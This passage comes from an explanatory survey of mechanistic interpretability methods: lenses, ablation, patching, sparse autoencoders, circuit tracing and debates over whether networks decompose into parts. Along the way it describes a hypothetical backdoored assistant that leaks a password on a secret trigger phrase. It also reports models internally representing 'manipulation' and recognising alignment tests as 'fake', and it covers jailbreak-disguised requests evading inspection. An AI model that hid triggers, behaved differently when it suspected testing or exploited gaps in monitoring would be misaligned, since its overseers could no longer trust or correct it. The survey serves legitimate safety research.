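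In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence. The lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones.

The method has several weaknesses. It relies on a linear approximation, which Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. Its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. It also reads only single tokens, so a word the model splits into pieces, such as "photoperiodism", might appear only as "photo". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results with an improved lens that gives little or no weight to groups of activations that produce poor readouts.

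An assessor should worry more about concepts that the lens misses. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked when the events took place. The model evidently used the information in both cases, even though the lens showed it in only one.

### Testing for causes

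Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a model uses a concept because they can read it inside the model. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) points out that a concept can be readable partway through a model without affecting what the model does next.

Suppose a simple email assistant blocks any message containing a password. Three of its neurons, A, B and R, each equal 1 if there is a password and 0 if there isn't. The assistant blocks the message if A + B is at least 1. Nothing later in the network uses R.

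| Password in the message? | Researchers' change | A | B | R | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Set R to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Yes | Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Set A and B to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| No | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| No | Set R to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| No | Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A probe on R would predict perfectly whether the assistant blocks a message, even though R has no effect on the decision. Removing A also changes nothing, but only because B is enough on its own. Someone who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the three mattered. Testing every combination would show which neurons matter here, but 20 neurons have more than a million combinations.

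Removing a part in this way is called ablation. Researchers overwrite its activation with zero or with its average value and see whether the behaviour changes. If the activation is never zero in normal use, setting it to zero may make the network fail simply because its state is unusual.

Activation patching makes a more controlled change by copying activations from another run of the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the Louvre prompt and save the activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt, replace one layer's output with the saved version, and measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer shows where the model handles the identity of the landmark. Patching parts that only recognise English,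 or a question about location, has no effect because both prompts share these properties.

Copying from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether a part is *necessary* for the answer "Rome". Copying the other way tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore "Rome". The email assistant has two backup paths, so only the sufficiency test finds both A and B. If the assistant needed both neurons to block a message, only the necessity test would find them.

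Backups also occur in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that take over when researchers remove the heads that normally perform a task. In one study, the backups made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the measured effect of removing the original heads greatly understated their importance.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream and observe how the model's behaviour changes. They can also swap one concept for another. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport, found "soccer" in the lens, and replaced its direction with the one for "rugby". The model then said it had thought of rugby. Across many categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. When they removed the part visible to the lens from ordinary representations of the concepts and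 swapped what remained, the swap worked only 5 per cent of the time, although the remainder made up about 93 per cent of the representations' variance.

This is good evidence that the directions found by the lens affect what the model reports. Steering is weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention, because strong enough steering can create a state that never occurs in normal use.

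### Measuring faithfulness and completeness

Researchers can use the same interventions to measure how faithfully and how completely an explanation captures the network's computation. To test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient, they often overwrite everything outside it with activations from other prompts and measure how much of the original performance remains. They can also overwrite the circuit itself and measure how much performance is lost, which tests whether the circuit is necessary.

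In the email assistant, a circuit containing only A scores 100 per cent for sufficiency and 0 for necessity, while a circuit containing A and B scores 100 per cent for both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness includes just one of the paths that can replace each other. A search for small, faithful circuits therefore tends to leave out the backups. This is a serious omission for a safety claim, because the backup may be the path that causes the harm.

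Researchers need another measure for sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which replace activations with reconstructions. A common one is loss recovery:

(L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original),

where each L is the model's average prediction error under the stated condition. If the error is 3.0 normally, 8.0 with the layer's output removed and 3.5 with the reconstruction in its place, loss recovery is 4.5/5, or 90 per cent. The score depends partly on how badly the model does without the layer. If removing the layer raised the error only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would score 50 per cent.

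Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. An explanation with a much higher score could still miss a dangerous exception, because these scores are averages. Suppose an email assistant leaks a password only when a message contains a secret phrase, and one test message in a million contains it. An explanation that leaves out the phrase will still predict the assistant's decision correctly in 99.9999 per cent of the tests.

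Researchers can be more confident in a mechanism when different tests agree. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence for a circuit combines four results: patching the circuit restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples. Few explanations have passed tests as demanding as those applied to the explanation of a small network that learned to add.

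### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised these and failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the pairs it had never seen.

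Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

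For each possible answer c, the last step computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. The network mainly uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

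Several kinds of evidence supported this mechanism. Sines and cosines at the five frequencies reproduced the weights that turn neuron activations into answers, with an error below 0.55 per cent. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons with their formulas, the network's error rose by only 3 per cent and its accuracy didn't change.

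The researchers also removed parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything else reduced its error by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten sine and cosine directions from the neuron activations, the error rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give.

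Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to track the circuit during training, by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, which could not be seen in the test scores. The sudden improvement on new pairs came later, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

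This is about as convincing as an explanation of a trained network gets, but the case was unusually easy. The network did one task with one circuit, and the researchers knew the right answer for every input. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work and depended on choosing suitable mathematics. In later work on multiplication with remainders, the same kind of analysis made the network look complicated, with every frequency involved. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the network was turning multiplication into addition, much as logarithms do, and that its structure looked simple again under the matching mathematical transform.

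A different training run can also produce a different mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks trained with different settings learned different circuits for the same addition task. An assessor therefore can't assume that an explanation of one network applies to another that gives the same answers.

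A computer could check all 12,769 of the adding network's inputs in moments, so nobody would need an explanation to certify it. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts and about 125 trillion three-token prompts.

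## How much of a large language model has been explained?

Nobody has explained a commercial language model anywhere near as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues explained their adding network. Researchers have found millions of features in such models, worked out the main steps behind some individual answers, and learned to detect certain concepts that a model uses but does not state in its output. Most of these results include a percentage, but the percentages measure different things, and none measures how much of a model researchers understand.

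### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find readable features in a one-layer language model. It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the network, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

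Many features matched concepts that people would recognise. One responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, deception or errors in code. Changing the strength of such features could change the model's output in the way their labels suggested.

The figure of 34 million is misleading because about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. That left about 12 million live features. In the smallest dictionary only 2 per cent were dead, so the share of dead features grew with dictionary size.

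To check how complete the dictionaries were, the researchers took concepts the model clearly knew and looked for matching features. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training data almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The pattern was regular enough that, as a rule of thumb, a dictionary with N live features has about an even chance of including a concept that appears once in every N tokens. To find a feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens, researchers would need around a billion live features.

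This is a problem for an assessor who wants a list of everything dangerous that a model can represent, because some dangerous things rarely come up in text. The model may also have a concept that is missing from the list. For example, a dictionary without a feature for New York City could still represent it by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State.

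All of these figures describe one layer. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features the model has, and thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer than exist.

### What a model loses when it runs on reconstructions

Researchers can also measure how much worse a model performs when it runs on an autoencoder's reconstructions. Loss recovery is too generous a measure of this because its baseline is the model with the residual stream deleted, which performs so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

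*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, therefore expresses the damage as lost training compute. A language model's error falls fairly predictably as developers use more compute to train it, so researchers can measure the damaged model's error and work out how much compute an undamaged model would need to reach the same error. When GPT-4 ran on reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, its error matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

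The choice of measure greatly affects an autoencoder's score. Suppose a model's error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is its training compute, and is 2.0 at full compute. With a tenth of the compute, the error would be 2.0 × 10^0.05, or about 2.24. Suppose also that the error is 2.24 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the residual stream, and 10 when the residual stream is deleted. The autoencoder would then score (10 − 2.24)/(10 − 2), or 97 per cent, on loss recovery, but only 10 per cent when measured by equivalent training compute.

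The compute figure is more informative, because small differences in error can separate a mediocre model from a very good one. But it doesn't mean that OpenAI understood a tenth of GPT-4. The reconstructions replaced the activations at one point in the network while the rest of GPT-4 worked as usual, and the test can be run without knowing what any of the 16 million features means.

### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

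Even a complete list of features would not show how a model uses them. Anthropic addressed this in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for building attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders. In the second, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features across all layers.

One of their examples is about planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line, although a model that writes one token at a time could have improvised until it needed a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated one for "green" at the line break, the model became likely to end the line differently.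 The same change at other positions had no effect.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Haiku may not always plan, or the dictionary may lack features for some of the words Haiku plans. The researchers could not tell which. An assessor who found no worrying feature would likewise be unable to tell whether the model had nothing worrying to find or the dictionary had missed it.

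When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses parallel paths. Some features estimate the size of the sum, while others work like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The paths combine late in the network to produce 95. This differs from the method taught in school and from the rotations in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

Ameisen and colleagues could also check their labels for arithmetic features, which is rarely possible for other features, by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found they had made numerous mistakes when they relied on example texts. One feature that seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5" in fact detected 6 + 9. They expected labels to be even less reliable for features related to refusing requests, where no one can test every case.

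Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, they think their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the researchers selected the prompts and judged the results themselves, the figure does not mean that they explained a quarter of Haiku's behaviour.

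### What the graphs leave out

A replacement model gave the same answer as the original half the time, but this often-quoted result comes from a small 18-layer research model, not Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence. This excluded the easiest cases, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. However, the transcoder for Haiku was less accurate, with an average reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent against 11.5 per cent for the small model. Barez and colleagues add that the test used short texts from the transcoder's training data, and that replacement models do worse on complex reasoning than on recalling facts.

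Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error terms, the unexplained corrections that make its output match the original model's. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's important parts that comes from features. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the answer entirely through features. One typical graph for the small model scored 0.80 for completeness but 0.61 for replacement, because small gaps add up over several steps.

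These scores apply to the full graph, which is far too large to read. Removing the weaker parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers completeness by about 20 per cent. In one example, it reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 27 and lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.58. The simple diagrams in the published papers leave out even more.

The errors were worst in a case that matters for safety. Haiku refused to write a program that searches for passwords, even though the request was disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Attackers often use inputs like this, which differ from the text researchers train transcoders on.

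Attention causes another gap. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model took the letter from the option marked as correct. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the method takes the attention weights as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, introduced a way to include the causes of attention in attribution graphs. This addressed one of the most serious omissions, but not the reconstruction errors.

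### DeepMind's test against a simpler method

In the same month as Anthropic's circuit papers, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than a much simpler method. They reasoned that autoencoders should already help with some practical task if they were a real advance. They tested the autoencoders on detecting whether a user of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, wanted help with something harmful.

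The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts, a mix of harmful requests and ordinary ones. The main test used a separate set of 3,850 prompts that differed from the training data. Some were harmful requests inside types of jailbreak (instructions meant to get round a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. The team expected autoencoders to do well on this test because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

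Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the activations did best on the new prompts. It scored 0.999, which means that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9 per cent of the time. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. Those that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt, but distinctly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The reconstruction also lost some of the information, since a linear probe on the reconstructed activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one on the originals.

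The team could think of several explanations. Harmful intent might not be a basic concept for the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might have no feature for it. Or the autoencoder might have failed to learn it. Either way, someone looking in the dictionary for a "harmful intent" feature would have missed information that was in the activations. The probe doesn't show how Gemma works out or uses a person's intent, but its success shows that this task didn't require such an explanation.

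After this result and similar ones from other groups, Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but keep them as a tool. The autoencoders had revealed that the harmless training prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, which a probe could have exploited. Correcting such flaws in the training data probably helped the linear probe as well.

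### Replies and retests

A team at Anthropic got a slightly better result with autoencoders when trying to detect misuse of biology. Its detectors used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many words. Smith and colleagues found little benefit from this in their task, perhaps because Gemma collects the relevant information at the end of the user's message.

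In a broader comparison across many datasets, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat simple baselines, even in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce data. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets, the one task at which autoencoders had seemed to excel. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is.

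These comparisons test autoencoders fairly as detectors but less fairly as tools for discovery, which is mostly how the Anthropic papers use them. Discoveries are harder to score, and few studies compare them with what a researcher could have found by reading the model's output.

Karvonen and colleagues (2026), cited by Barez and colleagues, gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how the model would behave if its situation were different. These agents did no better than agents that had only transcripts.

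### The workspace and other work in 2026

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens to study newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeats the main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It argues that the concepts visible through the lens serve as a "global workspace", neuroscientists' term for a small store of information that many brain processes can draw on. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

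The workspace seems to hold at most about 25 concepts at a time and accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations at any layer, but it has a disproportionately large influence on the model's answers. When the researchers swapped one concept for another by changing only the small part of its representation that lies inside the workspace, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials.

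In tests of the models' alignment, the lens also detected words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" in the workspace when the output did not mention them. It detected "fake" and "fictional" too, a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations sometimes led to malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

Gurnee and colleagues have therefore made a small and important part of the model easier to read. But reading "manipulation" at an intermediate layer doesn't show which computation produced it. Most of what the model represents also lies outside the workspace.

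Researchers are still improving the older methods. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect on the answer because that feature dealt with the numerical codes programmers use for colours.

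To see whether better descriptions would help, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar features in which only one affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, and scored each ranking from 0 (the right feature came first) to 1 (it came last). With the standard example texts, Claude averaged 0.457, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Information about each feature's later effects lowered the score to 0.355 at best. The experiment is small and preliminary, and the groups were deliberately difficult. But it suggests that millions of labelled features may include many whose labels don't reveal what they do.

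### The cost of finding more

Anthropic could have trained a bigger dictionary, but the compute required may grow much faster than the number of features. Training an autoencoder takes compute roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. Templeton and colleagues suggest that if the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features, so compute grows with the square of that number. On that assumption, going from 12 million live features to a billion, an 83-fold increase, would take about 7,000 times as much compute and would still cover only one layer.

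Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, and that the field would need far more efficient algorithms. Training cross-layer transcoders also takes a lot of compute because they connect so many pairs of layers. The 18-layer research model has 17 MLP layers, so its transcoder needs weights for 153 pairs instead of 17. Anthropic's researchers can reuse the transcoder for every prompt they study, but they have to train a new one for each new model.

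Interpreting the results also takes time. An attribution graph covers only a single prompt, yet it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after researchers remove the weaker parts.

The Jacobian lens is much simpler to set up, since it needs only one matrix per layer and no dictionary. Linear probes take even fewer resources, but both methods give researchers less detail.

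### Why nobody can give a percentage

The table lists the main figures and what each is a share of.

| Model | Figure | Share of what? | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | At least 65% | Variance in the activations at one layer | Whether the features are the ones the model uses |
| GPT-4 | 10% | Training compute needed for the same error | Whether anyone understands the features |
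| 18-layer research model | 50% | Selected prompts with the same most likely next token | Whether both models reached it in the same way |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% | Prompts on which researchers gained satisfying insight | Most of the mechanisms behind those answers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 10% | Variance in the activations that lies in the workspace | How the model computes what appears there |

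Averaging or multiplying these figures would make no sense, and each fails as a measure of understanding for its own reasons. Even the share of variance, which looks the most like a percentage understood, can be far off. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, so that they could check the answers. Three of the four leading types captured about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The method may work better on real activations, but no one can check, because nobody knows the true features of a real model.

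A real model may not have one true set of features to count. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. The common, clear features tend to reappear, while the rare ones vary. If two autoencoders describe the same activations about equally well with different features, there is no obvious total to measure either set against.

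Counting behaviours instead of features has a similar problem. The 60 to 80 per cent that Barez and colleagues give for a typical circuit refers to a behaviour that somebody chose to study. There is no list of everything a language model can do, and even if there were, someone would have to decide whether writing a sonnet should count as much as helping with a cyberattack.

A useful claim about coverage therefore has to specify the model, the inputs, the part of the computation and the test. The claim that researchers understand, say, 5 per cent of a language model specifies none of these and isn't worth repeating. The estimate that Anthropic had found at most 3 per cent of Sonnet's features is only slightly better. It seems to count the dead features, and without them the figure drops to about 1.2 per cent. It also rests on Amodei's guess at the total number of features, and Templeton and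 colleagues, who built the dictionary, doubted whether it was right to think in terms of "all the features".

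## Do neural networks have parts that can be understood separately?

A list of "all the features" would help an assessor only if each feature, or some other kind of part, could be understood separately. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the circuit for addition suggest that some parts can be. Critics think these are exceptions, and that a large network is more like the weather, which scientists don't explain by describing each molecule.

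### The argument from complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make this case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections between them.
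2. The behaviour of such a system arises from many of these connections at once, and not from a few identifiable parts.
3. A description that included them all would be too long for anyone to use.
4. A shorter description has to leave out unusual cases, and these are often where the danger lies.

If all four are true, a part-by-part account will either be unmanageably long or leave out important details. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and that safety plans should assume it will fail.

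To support the third premise, they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that someone can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. If such a short explanation existed, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

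An explanation of a neural network could be far longer than a paragraph, even long enough to fill a library, and still be usable if the network divides into parts the way an airliner does. Nobody can keep an airliner's whole design in mind, but separate teams check its parts. Each team needs to know only what the other parts are supposed to do, which is much shorter to describe than how they do it.

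The fourth premise is harder to answer. The email assistant that leaks a password when given a secret phrase is an unusual case of this kind, and an explanation that omits the phrase still looks almost perfect on average.

### When a system can be studied in parts

The second premise is about emergence. An emergent property belongs to a whole but not to any of its parts. A traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. But emergence doesn't rule out an explanation in terms of parts. Cars join the jam at the back and leave it at the front, which explains why it moves backwards. Similarly, no single neuron in the network that learned to add can add, but Nanda and colleagues explained how the neurons do so together.

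Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, proposed a more useful test in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Each part then behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other parts affect it only through an overall quantity, such as an average.

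Simon's example was a building whose rooms contain cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Each cubicle's temperature moves towards its neighbour's at a rate per minute equal to the difference between them. It also moves towards the temperature of one cubicle in the other room, but a hundredth as fast for the same difference. A difference between two cubicles in the same room halves in about 21 seconds, but a difference between the rooms' average temperatures takes about 35 minutes. We can therefore predict the next few seconds by studying each room separately, and the next hour from the two averages alone.

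So weak connections can make a system easier to study, contrary to what the first premise suggests, but this depends on how their effects add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 inputs to a neuron, each with an effect of 0.01. If each input pushes up or down at random, their total effect is typically about 0.01 × √10,000, or 1. If they all push the same way, the total is 100. An explanation that works on ordinary text relies on these small effects cancelling out, and an attacker can search for text on which they don't.

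Simon expected near-decomposability to be common in nature because evolution can build complicated organisms faster out of stable parts. It is less clear why training a neural network would produce it, since training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't reward keeping parts separate. We therefore have to examine trained networks to find out whether they are nearly decomposable.

### Computational irreducibility

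Another objection would apply even if a network divided neatly into parts. Peter Park argues in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) that advanced AI systems will probably be computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can predict what they will do without going through the same steps. Astronomers can use a simplified model of the solar system to predict the Earth's position far in the future. Park expects an AI agent and its surroundings to behave more like an ecosystem, whose future can't be predicted faster than it unfolds.

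Park offers the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, as a warning. Almost a thousand neuroscientists had boycotted it within a year of its launch. Park blames its failure on irreducibility, but commenters on his essay thought poor management and excessive ambition were at least as likely to be the cause.

Even if Park is right about irreducibility, an irreducible system can still have properties that we can prove without running it. Consider a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle. At each step, a cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes white. The pattern soon looks random. Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea of computational irreducibility, suspected that nobody could find the colour of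 the middle cell after a million steps without running essentially all of them. But it's easy to prove, without running any steps, that after any number of steps t, every cell more than t places from the middle is still white, because black can spread by only one cell per step.

Many safety claims are more like the claim about the outer cells. An assessor doesn't need to know every word that a chatbot will write, only that it will never write certain things. A commenter named Erik similarly argued that someone who knows roughly how the chess program AlphaZero works can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Another commenter, Beth, thought that Park's argument "proves much too much", since people are at least as complicated as AI systems, and we predict them quite well from their goals and habits.

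Park accepted that broad predictions are possible, but still worried that researchers would base them on data from familiar situations and that the predictions would fail in unfamiliar ones. One reply was that predictions in ecology often fail under new conditions while those in chemistry usually hold up, and that it's hard to know in advance which of these sciences interpretability will resemble. Another commenter agreed with Park because harm can also come from a long chain of events outside the AI system, which nobody could predict by examining its internals.

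The proof about the coloured cells is short because the claim follows from one simple fact about the rule. But nobody has found a comparably simple fact about a language model that would imply the model never helps someone build a weapon.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Even if a system has separate parts, researchers could fail to find them. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. Because engineers had designed the chip, Jonas and Kording knew what a correct explanation would look like.

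In one test, Jonas and Kording removed each of the chip's transistors in turn and checked whether three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games started, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that one game happens to need and the others don't, so it would be a mistake to call one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", as a neuroscientist might. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, although these had no direct role in producing it. Their methods picked up a few real features of the chip, such as its clock signal, but not how its parts work together.

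The chip is about as decomposable as a machine can be, so failing to find separate parts in a system is weak evidence that it has none. The poor results that Hendrycks and Hiscott list could therefore reflect poor methods.

Full access to a network's values helps researchers only if they use it for better experiments, such as activation patching. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated chip, and it wasn't enough. Copying the result of one addition on the chip into a different one would have shown that the supposed *Donkey Kong* transistors belonged to an adder. Beren, a commenter on Park's essay who had worked in neuroscience, points out that people who study networks also know the exact learning rule and the training data, can run many experiments on identical copies, and get results immediately, while a neuroscientist may spend months training mice. Brains remain difficult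 to understand, and The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) suggests that neuroscientists may need a new concept of understanding for many complex behaviours.

### Overlap, backups and rules of thumb

Superposition is the best-known reason to doubt that a network's parts are separate. When features overlap, reading one of them picks up some interference from the others. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. If 100 other features are active with a strength of 1, the error in reading a feature is around √(100/4,096), or 0.16. If 4,000 are active, the error is about 1, as large as the feature itself.

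Features in superposition are therefore nearly decomposable as long as few are active at once. But real features don't point in random directions, and related ones may overlap more, so interference could be worse than estimated on some inputs.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers often treat such neurons as a sign of superposition, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other possible causes. The features may lie along separate directions that don't line up with the neurons, which is fairly harmless because researchers only have to find the right directions. The network may represent features nonlinearly, so that no single direction corresponds to them. Or it may respond to combinations of things without having features at all, which would be the worst case for researchers trying to list a network's features.

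Self-repair, in which a network compensates for a removed part, is a different kind of problem. McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later one often compensated. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training and so encourages backups. Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that these repairs are usually incomplete and vary from prompt to prompt.

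Hendrycks and Hiscott see strong support for their view in a similar finding, that models often keep largely the same behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They think the organisation of the components must therefore matter more than the components themselves. However, an airliner can also fly after losing an engine, and engineers understand its engines very well. A network with backups can still have parts, but a complete account of it has to include the backups, and nobody has a list of them for a language model.

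The parts of a network can also be easy to understand but too numerous to add up to a simple explanation, as in the arithmetic of language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded that several open models relied on a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each recognise some pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron might favour answers between 150 and 180, another answers that end in 8, and a third answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. No single rule explains why the model should get the next problem right. To find out where the model fails, researchers would have to check how the rules combine for every pair of numbers.

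Perhaps these researchers missed a simpler pattern. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that some models of similar size place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, rather like the small network that Nanda and colleagues explained. The two accounts may describe the same neurons at different levels. If so, whether the model seems to have a few parts or hundreds depends partly on the mathematics researchers use to describe it.

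### The case for single neurons

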